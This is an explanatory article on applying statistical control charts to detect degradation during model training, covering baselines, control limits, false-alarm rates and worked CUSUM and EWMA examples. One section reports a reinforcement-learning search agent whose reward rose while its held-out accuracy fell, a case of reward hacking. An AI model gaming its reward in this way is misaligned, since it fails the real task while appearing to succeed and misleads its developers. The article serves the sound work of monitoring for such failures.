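# Control charts for detecting degradation during model training: baselines, limits and false-alarm guarantees

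## Training runs, degradation and the idea of a control chart

A control chart is a plot of one measurement over time, with limits drawn on it. The limits are calculated from earlier measurements, taken while the process seemed to be working normally. A later point outside the limits raises an alarm. Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to decide when variation in a product deserves investigation. People training a machine-learning model can use them too, in the hope of noticing that the model is getting worse before more computing time goes into it.

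Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. A training run is the whole of this process, from start to planned end. Developers of language models usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and then move on to post-training, which shapes its answers. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and each update to the parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely.

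### What a run records, and how it goes wrong

Software logs a few numbers during a training run. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) catalogues how these numbers look when a run is failing, based on experience with one or a few graphics processors at a time.

| Signal | What it measures | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The quantity that training tries to lower, such as error in predicting the next word | It stops being a number at all |
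| Gradient norm | The size of the slope from which the next update is computed | Sudden spikes |
| Reward | The average score of the model's answers in reinforcement learning | A rise that no independent test confirms |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words | Collapse, sometimes followed by an explosion |
| Divergence from a reference model | How far the output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen earlier copy | A climb without bound |
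| Held-out score | Performance of a saved copy (a checkpoint) on questions kept out of training | A fall, above all while the reward rises |

Degradation is a lasting loss, during training, of something the model had or should have gained. It takes at least three forms, which leave quite different traces in the run's logs.

Sudden divergence is the crudest form of degradation. Verma describes a case caused by one setting, the clip, which restricts how much one update can change the model. Carrying the value 0.2 over from one reinforcement-learning algorithm to another that needs roughly 0.0003 or 0.0004 produces a gradient norm of about a million and a loss that is not a number on the first step. This failure is obvious without a control chart. Other crashes happen more gradually. In a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each word to a few specialised sub-networks, the routing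 can shift between updates until the algorithm's comparison of old and new probabilities breaks down. That usually takes fewer than 50 steps, and a chart might detect the problem as it develops.

An ability can also decline so slowly that no single step looks alarming. If the training loss mistakenly includes text returned by a search tool, as well as the model's own words, the model starts reciting retrieved passages and its held-out scores fall over the course of training. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Verma describes students pushed so hard toward the teacher that their answers lost their variety and held-out quality dropped after 200 steps or more.

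The third form is unwanted behaviour that develops while the reward rises, usually called reward hacking. Verma trained a search agent on a reward that combined a score for correctness, a bonus for answers grounded in the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive tool calls, repeated searches and malformed commands. The bonus and penalties applied whether or not the answer was right. At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the reward was near 0.50 and the match rate had fallen to about 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that answers were hitting the length limit and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

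These runs come from one practitioner working with small budgets, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. But in the search agent's run, a chart that tracked only drops in reward would not have raised an alarm at step 1,000, so choosing which signal to monitor comes before choosing a limit.

### Shewhart's idea

Held-out scores wobble even when nothing is wrong. So does everything else in the logs, and someone has to decide which wobbles to investigate.

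Walter Shewhart met the same problem in the manufacture of telephone equipment for the Bell system. Hindle (2024), in *Shewhart's Great Discovery*, dates his first control chart to an internal memo of May 16, 1924. In the memo, which Hunter reproduces in *The First Control Chart*, Shewhart offered a form of inspection report that would show whether changes in the percentage of defective apparatus were significant. Three years later, in *Quality Control* (1927), he described a controlled product as one whose deviations are no larger than chance can account for.

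Shewhart (1931) gives the full argument in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, starting with a handwriting exercise. Someone who writes the letter *a* repeatedly, trying to make every copy the same, will fail because the paper, the pencil and many unknown influences vary. Yet the letters remain recognisably that person's and vary within a stable range. Shewhart therefore called a phenomenon controlled when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future. He added that the prediction must include at least an approximate probability that the phenomenon will fall inside those limits.

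In a controlled process, the remaining variation comes from chance causes, which are many unknown influences that together produce a steady pattern. An assignable cause is an influence outside that steady system that an investigator can find and remove. The wrong clip setting is an assignable cause. Random differences in which questions a batch contains, or in which words the model samples during a test, are ordinary variation.

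Shewhart's opening example shows what limits add to judging a plot by eye. He plotted the monthly fraction of defective pieces for two kinds of apparatus over a year. For type A, the average fraction p was 0.0109, from about 483 pieces a month. He set the limits at three standard deviations from that average, where the standard deviation of a monthly fraction from n pieces is √(p(1 − p)/n). The upper limit comes to about 0.025, and two months exceeded it, at 0.0301 and 0.0280. Investigators later found at least some of the causes. Type B's November fraction was also 0.0280, but inspectors had examined only about 149 pieces of type B a month. The same formula puts its upper limit near 0.033, and no month exceeded it. The formula also applies to a held-out test that counts right and wrong answers, so scores vary considerably more by chance on a test of 150 questions than on one of 480.

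Shewhart set the limits at three standard deviations because, he wrote, experience had shown this to be an acceptable value. He did not derive it from probability theory. The choice is an economic balance, since narrow limits waste effort on searches for trouble that does not exist and wide ones let real trouble pass. He also justified the limits by practical results. Across about thirty telephone items made in the millions, the share in control rose from 68% to 84% between 1923–24 and late 1926 as engineers removed the causes behind out-of-limit points, and the average defect rate fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. He conceded that this evidence showed only that causes turn up when points fall outside the limits, not that none exist when points stay inside. A study of insulation material provided some evidence for the latter. After engineers had removed the causes they could find, every point in a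 new series lay inside the limits, and considerable further searching found no other causes.

### Baseline, limits and a worked example

The baseline is the data that define normal behaviour. For a training run, it might be an early stretch of the same run, a moving window of recent measurements, or other completed runs. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2023) describes how practitioners then work in two phases. In Phase I they look back over the baseline data, remove points that they can trace to assignable causes, and set the limits. In Phase II they compare new measurements with those limits as they arrive, and each comparison is one check.

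Phase I matters because assignable causes in the baseline data widen the control limits. Shewhart's first series of 204 insulation measurements contained such causes. The standard deviation of the whole series was about 465 megohms, while an estimate from the spread within successive groups of four was about 328. Limits based on the larger figure would have been about 40% too wide because the shifts the chart was meant to detect had inflated the standard deviation.

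Here is the procedure on invented numbers. Suppose a team is training a model to write code and wants to know whether it is losing arithmetic. At ten early checkpoints the model scores, in per cent:

71, 69, 70, 72, 68, 70, 71, 69, 73, 67

The mean is 70. The squared deviations from it add up to 30, and dividing by 9 (one less than the number of values) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 1.83. Three standard deviations are about 5.5, so the control limits, the values at which the chart raises an alarm, are 64.5 and 75.5. A score of 66 at the next checkpoint would not raise an alarm, but a score of 63, which is 3.8 standard deviations below the mean, would.

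The number on the plot is called the chart statistic. In this example it is the raw score, but it could also combine results from several checks, as the CUSUM (cumulative sum) and EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) do to catch small, lasting shifts sooner.

### False alarms and delay

A false alarm is an alarm when nothing is wrong. In the textbook case, the measurements are independent and normally distributed, and we know their mean and standard deviation exactly. A point then falls outside three-sigma limits by chance with probability 0.0027, half of it on each side, so the average number of checks before a false alarm is 1/0.0027, or about 370. This average is called the in-control average run length, or ARL0, and *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* gives the same derivation. "Run length" here means the number of checks and is unrelated to the length of a training run.

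None of the textbook conditions is safe to assume in training. Successive checkpoints are versions of the same model, so their scores may well be correlated, and Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that positive correlation over time can produce many misleading signals. Normality fails for skewed measurements. In an example from *What are Control Charts?*, by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts with a Poisson distribution and a mean of 0.8 exceed the upper three-sigma limit with probability 0.009, nearly seven times the probability under a normal distribution. Gradient norms, which cannot go below zero and sometimes spike, are likely to be skewed the same way. For a stable process with any distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that no more than about 11% of points fall outside the three-sigma limits. Ten baseline values also give only estimates of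 the true mean and standard deviation. Shewhart expected that with very little data the false-alarm rate might be nearer five in a hundred than three in a thousand, which he thought was worth accepting.

Detection delay is the number of checks between the start of a degradation and the alarm. Suppose the arithmetic score drops permanently by one standard deviation, a little under two percentage points. Under the textbook conditions, each later check has a probability of about 0.023 of crossing a limit, so the average wait is 44 checks. If the run has only 30 checks left, the chance of no alarm is about one half. The chart detects a permanent drop of three standard deviations in two checks on average.

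Measuring the delay in a real run requires knowing when the degradation began, which can be hard to determine even in hindsight. Verma describes the search agent's reward and accuracy as diverging at step 1,302, but accuracy had already fallen substantially by step 1,000.

The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a training run is healthy. Shewhart stated explicitly that a value inside the limits does not prove that the process is unchanged. NIST gives the example of 25 points in a row above the centre line followed by five below it, where something is wrong even if all 30 points lie within the limits.

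### What a process does and what is acceptable

A control limit describes what a process usually does, whereas a specification limit describes what somebody will accept. According to the manual for the statistics package JMP, *Control Limits in Control Chart Builder* (2026), control limits are calculated from the data, and specification limits come from the customer or the design. In Shewhart's telephone example, inspectors judged each piece of apparatus against an engineering specification, and the chart's control limits then showed whether the monthly fraction of failures was unusual.

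The two can disagree in either direction. Suppose the team in the invented example will tolerate an arithmetic score of 60 or more, because the model's job is to write code. The checkpoint at 63 then triggers an alarm even though its score is acceptable. Conversely, a model that scores between 54 and 56 at every checkpoint is in control but unfit for use. Zwetsloot and colleagues find that virtually every research paper on Phase II assumes a chart should detect any change, however small, as fast as possible. They object to this assumption, and recommend first asking which changes matter in practice and widening the limits where small shifts do no harm. A ceiling set at the largest drift seen in harmless runs is a third kind of limit. It comes from data, as a control limit does, but it has no stated probability of being crossed.

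Training also conflicts with a more basic assumption in Shewhart's definition of control, that a process stays the same if nobody disturbs it. Some uses of control charts on neural networks come close to meeting this assumption. In *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto (2023) charted the internal representations that a trained network computes from incoming data, to detect changes in the data. The network was fixed, and they could assume that the historical data were stationary, meaning that their statistical properties did not change over time. In a training run, however, the network changes at every step, as it is meant to. A score that leaves its old range may be a sign of damage or of the learning the run was for. This raises the question of what one can conclude about a training run from an alarm or the absence of one.

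## Choosing a baseline when the run is meant to change

The meaning of an alarm depends on the baseline. A factory can usually take its baseline from a period of ordinary production, but a training run has no such period. The usual procedure for building a baseline still partly applies, and going through it shows where training departs from the charts' assumptions.

### Building a baseline, step by step

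Zwetsloot and colleagues add a Phase 0 before the usual Phases I and II, and a Phase III after them. In Phase 0, a team decides what to measure and how often, and checks that the measuring instrument works. For a training run, this means choosing the held-out questions and confirming that the scoring script gives consistent results on the same checkpoint. In Phase III, the maintenance phase, the team regularly checks whether the Phase I model still fits, and returns to Phase I if it does not.

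Phase I itself is a loop:

1. Collect measurements, in time order, from a period believed to be normal.
2. Plot them with provisional limits.
3. Look for an assignable cause behind anything that stands out.
4. Remove a point only after finding its cause, and only if that cause is removable.
5. Recompute the limits and return to step 2 until nothing else stands out.
6. Freeze the limits and begin monitoring.

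Inserting a score of 52 after the fifth of the ten invented arithmetic scores from earlier lowers their mean from 70 to 68.4 and raises their standard deviation from 1.83 to 5.70. The lower three-sigma limit is then 51.3, so the 52 widens the limits enough to fall inside them. In a baseline of ten or fewer values, no value can fall outside three-sigma limits computed from that same baseline, because a value in a sample of n can lie at most (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the mean, which is 2.85 when n is 10.

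One way round this is to use the moving range, the absolute difference between neighbouring values. Dividing the average moving range by 1.128 estimates the standard deviation from short-term variation alone. In the example, the moving ranges average 5.6, the estimate is 4.96, and the lower limit is 53.5, so the 52 now falls below it. *Design Strategies for Individual and Moving Range Control Charts* (Rigdon, Cruthis and Champ, 1994) recommends a short-term estimate of this kind for charts of single measurements. However, the ordinary standard deviation is the more efficient estimate when the data are independent, normal and free of faults.

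If the team finds in the logs that the scoring script cut answers short at that checkpoint, it removes the 52, and the limits return to 64.5 and 75.5. If it finds no explanation, it keeps the 52. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that removing valid data biases the estimates, and here it would make the limits too narrow. They also advise against transforming the data towards a normal distribution before checking stability, because the transformation can mask informative outliers. For example, taking logarithms of gradient norms makes their distribution look closer to normal, but it also shrinks the spikes that the team is looking for.

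Freezing, the last step, is the hardest to apply to training. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (Ross, 2026) holds the Phase I reference fixed throughout monitoring, since new observations could otherwise redefine what counts as in control. Phase III does allow revisions, and Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest re-examining the model with recent data that raised no alarm and updating the estimates if the process appears stable. These checks are a weak safeguard against slow degradation, because a decline too gradual to trigger the chart raises no alarm, and an update would build it into the new limits.

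### Why training has no steady state

A typical guideline, reported in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025), tells users to pick a steady-state period and collect 20 to 25 samples of four or five observations each. The review notes that most users assume their process is steady without checking whether its mean and variance are constant or whether its observations are independent.

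*Autocorrelation in Process Data*, from the documentation for the SAS statistics package, gives the model behind Shewhart limits for single measurements as x<sub>t</sub> = μ + ε<sub>t</sub>, where the mean μ is constant and the errors ε<sub>t</sub> are independent. The usual limits also require the errors to have constant variance.

A constant mean is a poor baseline for the loss in a real pretraining run. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack*, trained the smallest version of GPT-2 (about 124 million parameters) for 18,865 steps and measured its held-out loss every 250 steps. The loss fell from 6.11 at step 250 to 3.81 at step 2,000, 3.47 at step 6,250 and 3.26 at the end.

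The changes in loss also got smaller. Loss fell by 0.80 between steps 250 and 500, by 0.06 between steps 1,750 and 2,000, and by 0.01 between steps 6,000 and 6,250. Limits wide enough for the first thousand steps would flag almost nothing later. Part of this slowdown comes from the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large each update is. In this run the rate rose for 700 steps and then declined to zero. When Tran and Dang repeated the run through a different programming interface, the loss was 3.2598 at both step 18,750 and step 18,865. Since the schedule changes how far each update can move the model, it can also change how much the measurements vary at random.

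Correlation between successive checkpoints is harder to spot on a plot. If one checkpoint is slightly worse than the trend, the next is likely to be slightly worse than the trend too, and we can calculate how many false alarms this causes.

Suppose a measurement is stable and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and neighbouring values have correlation ρ. The difference between neighbours then has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). The moving-range method assumes ρ is zero, so what it actually estimates is σ√(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8:

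- the estimate is √0.2 = 0.447 of the true standard deviation;
- the "three-sigma" limits sit at 3 × 0.447 = 1.34 true standard deviations;
- about 18% of points fall outside them, against 0.27% for correctly placed limits.

Over 30 checks, we would expect about five crossings even if nothing were wrong. These would tend to cluster because the values are correlated, and a cluster of low points looks much like a lasting drop.

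Switching to the ordinary standard deviation helps only partly if the baseline is short. In a first-order autoregressive series, each deviation from the mean is a fixed fraction of the previous deviation plus new noise. If that fraction is 0.8, the variance computed from ten successive values averages 51% of the true variance. Limits meant to sit at three standard deviations then sit at roughly 2.1 true standard deviations, even before counting ordinary sampling error in the estimates.

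Limits based on short-term variation leave out slow shifts. This improved the limits for Shewhart's insulation data because those shifts had causes that engineers could remove. But if a healthy training run also wanders slowly, the limits will be too narrow. A single run's log may not be enough to tell whether slow changes are part of healthy training or have a removable cause.

Checking less often weakens the correlation between successive checks. In the autoregressive example, it falls from 0.8 between neighbouring checks to about 0.33 when only every fifth check is kept. However, it also means a longer wait before anyone looks at the model. Averaging several measurements has a similar drawback, and Zwetsloot and colleagues caution that too much averaging loses information.

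### Removing the trend and the correlation

Another response is to keep all the checks and chart something other than the raw measurement. *On Control Charts for Monitoring the Variance of a Time Series* (2012) credits Alwan and Roberts (1988) with showing that charts for independent data do not carry over directly to time series. One option it describes is to transform the series into independent residuals and plot those on a standard chart. The other is to chart the original series. This requires recalculating the limits to account for the correlation because, as *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) points out, the standard formulas give the wrong average run lengths for correlated data.

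Detrending means fitting a curve to the expected progress and charting the distance from it, but the curve may be inaccurate beyond the steps used to fit it. Tran and Dang observe that loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the step count. Such a line through their model's losses at steps 1,000 and 2,000 predicts a loss of 3.36 at step 4,000, but the healthy run measured 3.58, 6.5% higher. A chart with a 5% tolerance around the fitted line would therefore have raised false alarms well before a quarter of the training was over.

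Differencing charts the change since the last check, which avoids fitting a curve. A steady trend becomes a constant, which is easy to handle, but a permanent drop shows up in only one difference. Suppose the scores are independent with standard deviation σ. Their differences have standard deviation 1.41σ, so a permanent drop of 3σ shifts one difference by 2.1 standard deviations. The chance of an alarm at that check is about 19%, whereas a chart of the raw scores would have a 50% chance at every check after the drop. A chart that accumulates the differences can recover some of the lost sensitivity, but it also accumulates their errors.

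A residual chart models the correlation by predicting each value from the previous ones and plotting the prediction error. In the autoregressive example with ρ = 0.8, the errors have standard deviation 0.6σ. When the mean drops permanently by 3σ, the first error is about five of its own standard deviations below zero and has about a 98% chance of crossing a limit. When the mean drops permanently by only σ, that chance is about 9%. After that, the predictions follow the new, lower level, and the chance falls to about 0.4% per check, which means an average wait of more than 200 checks if the first check misses the drop. Residual charts therefore suit sudden damage much better than small lasting losses.

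Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend splitting the baseline whenever a chart depends on a fitted model. The first part is for fitting the model, and the second is for setting the limits from its prediction errors, because errors on the data used for fitting tend to be too small. For a training run, where the baseline is already short, this doubles the amount of baseline data needed.

None of these methods can distinguish a trend that training should produce from one it should not. If arithmetic ability declines steadily throughout the baseline, the fitted line slopes downwards too, and the chart counts further decline at that rate as normal. Deciding what the trend should be requires information from outside the series.

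### Four candidates for a baseline

| Baseline | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The run's own early window | Loss of an ability the model already had | Failure to gain something new; damage that began inside the window |
| A rolling window of recent checks | Sudden jumps | Slow decline |
| One reference curve, at the same step | Falling behind expected progress | How much healthy runs differ from one another |
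| Several completed control runs, at the same step | Falling behind, judged against the spread of healthy runs | Faults that all the control runs share; losses smaller than that spread |

An early window makes most sense as the baseline for a metric that should stay constant. For the invented coding model, the first ten arithmetic scores are a reasonable baseline, but the first ten coding scores are a poor one. If coding improves as planned, its score soon rises above the upper limit, and if the model later loses half the gain, the score may still be higher than every score in the window.

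Some drift may be acceptable even in arithmetic. For drifting processes, Ross uses an acceptable region, chosen in advance, and estimates the probability that the current value lies inside it. In the invented example, that region could be scores of 60 or more, which the team already tolerates.

A rolling window adapts to degradation as well as to legitimate learning. Suppose the arithmetic score falls by an average of 0.2 points per check, and the chart compares each score with the mean of the previous ten. Those ten scores are on average 5.5 checks old, so the expected gap is 1.1 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations. The gap stays the same however long the decline lasts, so after 100 checks the model has lost 20 points and the chart is no closer to signaling consistently. With limits frozen at the original baseline, the expected score would be below the lower limit after 28 checks. Rolling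 windows are well suited to detecting loss spikes, which are large and sudden.

Self-starting charts begin after a few values and add each new value to the baseline unless it raises an alarm. The window grows instead of moving, so early values keep some weight, but a slow decline still shifts the estimates. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that these charts also need strong assumptions about the underlying model, which can be impossible to verify.

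### A reference curve with the power to stop a run

Tran and Dang built a supervisor around a reference curve. They wanted to show that numbat, their own training software, could reproduce a known result from llm.c, a public implementation of GPT-2 training that also includes a script for the PyTorch framework. They first ran that script on the same three graphics cards they would use for numbat, with the same data and schedule, and recorded its held-out loss.

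During the numbat run, a separate program read the log every few minutes and compared each held-out loss with the reference at the same step. It compared losses only if they were measured on the same number of examples. If three consecutive evaluations were more than 5% above the reference, the program wrote a halt marker to disk and ended the run. Tran and Dang required three because one evaluation is noisy. The marker prevented the software that restarts crashed runs from restarting a run stopped on purpose.

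The 5% tolerance has no false-alarm probability attached. At step 2,000 it allowed a loss of up to 4.05, which the numbat run had reached around step 1,300. A run could therefore be about 700 steps behind before it counted as bad, and three bad evaluations in a row span another 500 steps.

Tran and Dang ran the reference a second time on another machine. The two reference losses differed by 0.0035 at step 2,000, and by no more than 0.015 at any of the eight evaluations for which they list both. Numbat's loss was lower than the first reference's at all eight, by 0.061 on average. A tighter band based on the difference between the two references would therefore have marked numbat's healthy run as abnormal, though in the favourable direction.

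Numbat's batches were 0.195% larger, so it had seen slightly more data at each step. They think this is the most likely reason for the gap, but their own figures make that hard to accept. At step 750 the extra data amounts to about one and a half steps of training, worth roughly 0.004 in loss, whereas the gap was 0.108, so something else separated the runs. For monitoring, this means the variation among repeats of a reference run may be far smaller than the difference between that reference and a healthy run on other software.

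The reference covered only the first 2,000 of 18,865 steps, because the cards were then needed for the run itself. For the remaining steps, Tran and Dang drew a curve from the last measured point to llm.c's published final loss of 3.29, interpolating in the logarithm of the step count. A fixed limit at the last measured value would have been useless, because the numbat run was already below it and could have stopped improving without crossing it. Exceeding the curve could produce a warning but could not stop the run, since the curve's shape was assumed and a false alarm might have stopped a healthy run that had taken days.

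The interpolation can be checked against the second reference, which continued to step 6,250. The interpolated loss at that step is about 3.57 and the measured loss was 3.50, so the curve was too lenient there by about 0.07.

After step 2,000, only a stall check, which needs no reference, could stop the run. It ends the run when a set number of evaluations in a row fail to improve on the best loss so far. This would stop a run whose loss levels off or climbs, but not one that keeps improving much too slowly. For the last 89% of the schedule, only a warning covered slow improvement.

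The pretraining run finished without intervention. Tran and Dang then fine-tuned another model on medical questions, this time with a complete reference curve. The supervisor issued 146 verdicts, of which 134 were normal and 12 came before there was anything to compare. It did not halt either run, but both were healthy, so there is no evidence yet on how well or how quickly it would catch a run that went wrong.

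### Completed runs as the baseline

Chemical engineers have worked for decades with processes that are meant to change. A batch of penicillin has a start and an end, and its temperature or concentration is supposed to change in between. *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes* (Nomikos and MacGregor, 1995) derives control limits for a new batch from the recorded trajectories of past ones. *Statistical Process Control of Batch Processes* (Nomikos, 1995) states that the only information the method needs is a database of past successful batches.

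In the simplest version for training, a team takes several completed healthy runs and computes the mean m(s) and standard deviation d(s) of their scores at each step s. For a new run with score x(s), it charts (x(s) − m(s))/d(s). Subtracting m(s) removes the expected change from learning, and dividing by d(s) adjusts for a spread that changes with the schedule. The charted values are still correlated, because a run that is below average at one check will probably be below average at the next.

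*Fault detection and diagnosis of batch process using dynamic ARMA-based control charts* (2021) handles the correlation by fitting a time-series model to each historical batch, combining the estimates, and charting the residuals of new batches. A related method, Qiu and Xiang's dynamic screening system (2014), needs no stable period in the monitored process. It estimates the normal pattern across a panel of processes and lets the mean change over time, according to *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020).

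The main obstacle is a shortage of comparable runs to use as a baseline. A penicillin example in *Real-time Monitoring of Functional Data* (2022) has 400 normal batches. Few teams will have that many comparable training runs, and teams training the largest models may have one or none.

Matching runs by step can also go wrong. Doan and Srinivasan note that batch processes are hard to compare because batches differ in length, key events happen at different times, and the data for the batch in progress are incomplete. Training has similar problems. For example, if one healthy run learns long division at step 3,000 and another at step 5,000, their long-division scores will differ widely at step 4,000, and limits based on that spread would be too wide to detect most degradation.

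Even without such events, healthy runs can differ from each other more than any single run varies. Suppose completed runs average 75 at some step, with a standard deviation of 5, while each run's own scores have a standard deviation of only 1.8. A run that had held steady at 80 and falls to 70 is one standard deviation below the average of the completed runs, but it has dropped by more than five of its own standard deviations. Medical testing has the same problem. *A comparison of methods to generate adaptive reference ranges in longitudinal monitoring* warns that population reference ranges can miss a meaningful change in one person when people differ from each other much more than each person varies.

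A partial answer combines the two comparisons by charting how much a run has changed relative to how much the completed runs changed over the same steps. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) used a check of this kind on small image-recognition networks. It subtracted the median change in the control runs at the same epoch (here, a fixed block of training steps) from the change in the run being checked.

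### Degradation already in the baseline

Kakati first tried each run's own epochs 30 to 60 as its baseline, then switched to the control runs. Of the 26 declines scored, 7 began inside that window. The window also overlapped the learning-rate warm-up, which ended at epoch 40. Moving the window earlier would have included more of the warm-up, and moving it later would have included more of the declines.

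This kind of contamination shifts the centre of the limits as well as widening them. Suppose the last four of the ten arithmetic scores are each 4 points lower because degradation has already started. The mean falls from 70 to 68.4, the standard deviation rises from 1.83 to 2.76, and the lower limit drops from 64.5 to 60.1. All ten scores are within the new limits, and the model could lose another 5 points from its degraded level of 66 without an alarm.

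The Phase I loop helps only if someone recognises that something is wrong. *VSCOUT* (2026), which proposes a neural-network method for cleaning baselines, notes that Phase I data rarely have labels for the bad periods and often mix brief disturbances with lasting shifts. A brief disturbance may stand out from the points around it, but a point within a lasting shift is surrounded by similar points. If the shift covers most of the window, the healthy points look like outliers. In Verma's search-agent run, the reward looked good while held-out accuracy fell, so a team relying on the reward could easily have accepted that period as a baseline.

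Completed runs can be contaminated too. Qiu and Xiang's method requires knowing from the start which processes are in control, and a control run that lost an ability without anyone noticing would shift the mean and widen the limits for every later run. But a completed run is much easier to vet than an early window, because the team can test the final model at length, review all its checkpoints, and exclude the run if it fails a criterion fixed in advance. The team has to judge an early window before seeing the rest of the run.

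## From baseline to alarm: the standard charts and what their false-alarm rates mean

Once a team has a baseline, it can put every new measurement x<sub>t</sub> on a common scale by subtracting the baseline mean μ<sub>0</sub> and dividing by the baseline standard deviation σ:

z<sub>t</sub> = (x<sub>t</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>) / σ

If the baseline consists of completed runs, μ<sub>0</sub> and σ come from those runs at the same step. The standard charts all start from z<sub>t</sub> and differ in how much past data they use. Their usual performance figures assume the textbook conditions described earlier, so a chart on a real training run may well do worse than those figures.

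### Four charts as algorithms

A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when |z<sub>t</sub>| > L, usually with L = 3. Each check ignores the results of earlier ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) note in *Quickest Change Detection* that this keeps the procedure simple but can cause unacceptable delays when the change is small.

The CUSUM chart, which Page proposed in 1954, adds up the evidence. To detect drops, it starts from C<sub>0</sub> = 0 and updates a running total at each check:

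C<sub>t</sub> = max(0, C<sub>t−1</sub> − z<sub>t</sub> − k)

The chart raises an alarm when C<sub>t</sub> exceeds h. A chart for increases reverses the sign of z<sub>t</sub>, giving C<sub>t</sub> = max(0, C<sub>t−1</sub> + z<sub>t</sub> − k), and a two-sided chart keeps both totals. The reference value k is an allowance subtracted at every check, so in a healthy run each total tends to fall by k per check and keeps returning to zero. After a permanent drop of δ standard deviations, the total for decreases tends to rise by δ − k per check, provided δ is larger than k.

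The usual choice for k comes from comparing two explanations of the data. Suppose a healthy measurement has mean 0 and a degraded one has mean −δ, both with standard deviation 1. The logarithm of the ratio of their probability densities at z is

−δz − δ²/2 = δ(−z − δ/2)

Adding these logarithms over successive checks measures the evidence for degradation. Dividing each one by the constant δ gives exactly the CUSUM increment, with k = δ/2. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives this rule and notes that k = 0.5, which targets a shift of one standard deviation, is a common default. Because k depends on the size of the shift, a team has to decide what size of loss matters before it sets up the chart.

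The EWMA chart averages the past with fading weights. Starting from Z<sub>0</sub> = 0, it calculates

Z<sub>t</sub> = λz<sub>t</sub> + (1 − λ)Z<sub>t−1</sub>

and raises an alarm when

|Z<sub>t</sub>| > L √( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)<sup>2t</sup>] )

The square root is the standard deviation of Z<sub>t</sub> in a healthy run. The term in square brackets soon approaches 1, and many charts omit it so that the limits are constant. Lucas and Saccucci expand the formula to show that a measurement j checks old has weight λ(1 − λ)<sup>j</sup>. With λ = 0.1, the last seven checks have about half the total weight. With λ = 1, past measurements have no weight and the chart is a Shewhart chart.

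The Page–Hinkley test, which is common in software for monitoring data streams, keeps a running sum that never resets. For drops, it computes m<sub>t</sub> = Σ(−z<sub>i</sub> − k) over all checks so far and records the lowest value the sum has reached, including its starting value of zero. It raises an alarm when the sum rises more than h above that minimum. Veeravalli and Banerjee derive the CUSUM recursion from a sum of this form, so with a fixed baseline the two methods raise alarms at the same checks. In practice they often differ because data-stream software usually replaces the fixed baseline mean with the running mean of all measurements so far.

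### A two-point drop, check by check

The invented arithmetic scores from earlier had a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 1.826. Suppose the model stays healthy for the first four monitoring checks, then its average score drops permanently to 68 from the fifth check, a fall of about 1.1 standard deviations. The CUSUM in the table uses k = 0.5 and h = 5. The EWMA uses λ = 0.1 and L = 2.814, which puts its constant limits at ±0.646.

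| Check | Score | z | CUSUM for drops | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 68 | −1.10 | 0.60 | −0.061 |
| 3 | 70 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.054 |
| 4 | 72 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 68 | −1.10 | 0.60 | −0.055 |
| 6 | 69 | −0.55 | 0.65 | −0.105 |
| 7 | 66 | −2.19 | 2.34 | −0.313 |
| 8 | 68 | −1.10 | 2.94 | −0.392 |
| 9 | 70 | 0 | 2.44 | −0.353 |
| 10 | 67 | −1.64 | 3.58 | −0.481 |
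| 11 | 68 | −1.10 | 4.18 | −0.543 |
| 12 | 69 | −0.55 | 4.23 | −0.544 |
| 13 | 67 | −1.64 | 5.37 (alarm) | −0.654 (alarm) |

The Shewhart chart raises no alarm because the lowest score, 66, is above its lower limit of 64.5. For a drop of this size, each check has only about a 3% chance of crossing the limit, so the average wait for an alarm is about 35 checks. Both other charts raise an alarm at check 13, the ninth check after the drop began.

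None of the nine scores is remarkable alone, and one is exactly 70, but together they reveal the drop because nearly all are on the same side. Over n checks, a drop of δ standard deviations adds nδ to the total on average, while random variation has a standard deviation of only √n, so the drop becomes easier to distinguish from noise as checks accumulate. The resets also help by preventing a long healthy stretch from building up a surplus that a later decline would have to cancel first.

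The Page–Hinkley sum for the same scores falls to −2.55 at check 4 and reaches 2.82 at check 13, a rise of 5.37, which is exactly the CUSUM value. Using a running mean that starts from the ten baseline scores, instead of the fixed baseline mean, gives a statistic of only about 3.2 at check 13 and no alarm. The running mean has fallen to 69.3 by then, so each low score adds less to the statistic. If the model stays at 68, the expected increment turns negative after about 16 checks, when the statistic has gained only about 3.4 on average. Unless chance variation carries it over the limit before then, this version may never detect the drop, for the same reason that a rolling window misses slow decline.

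### How long the charts take

The table lists average run lengths, meaning the average number of checks until an alarm, under textbook conditions. The values for the Shewhart chart and the two-sided CUSUM are published by JMP, and those for the EWMA with constant limits are the usual tabulated ones. The top row is ARL0, and the other rows are detection delays.

| Permanent shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart, L = 3 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.1, L = 2.814 |
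|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (healthy) | 370 | 465 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 31 |
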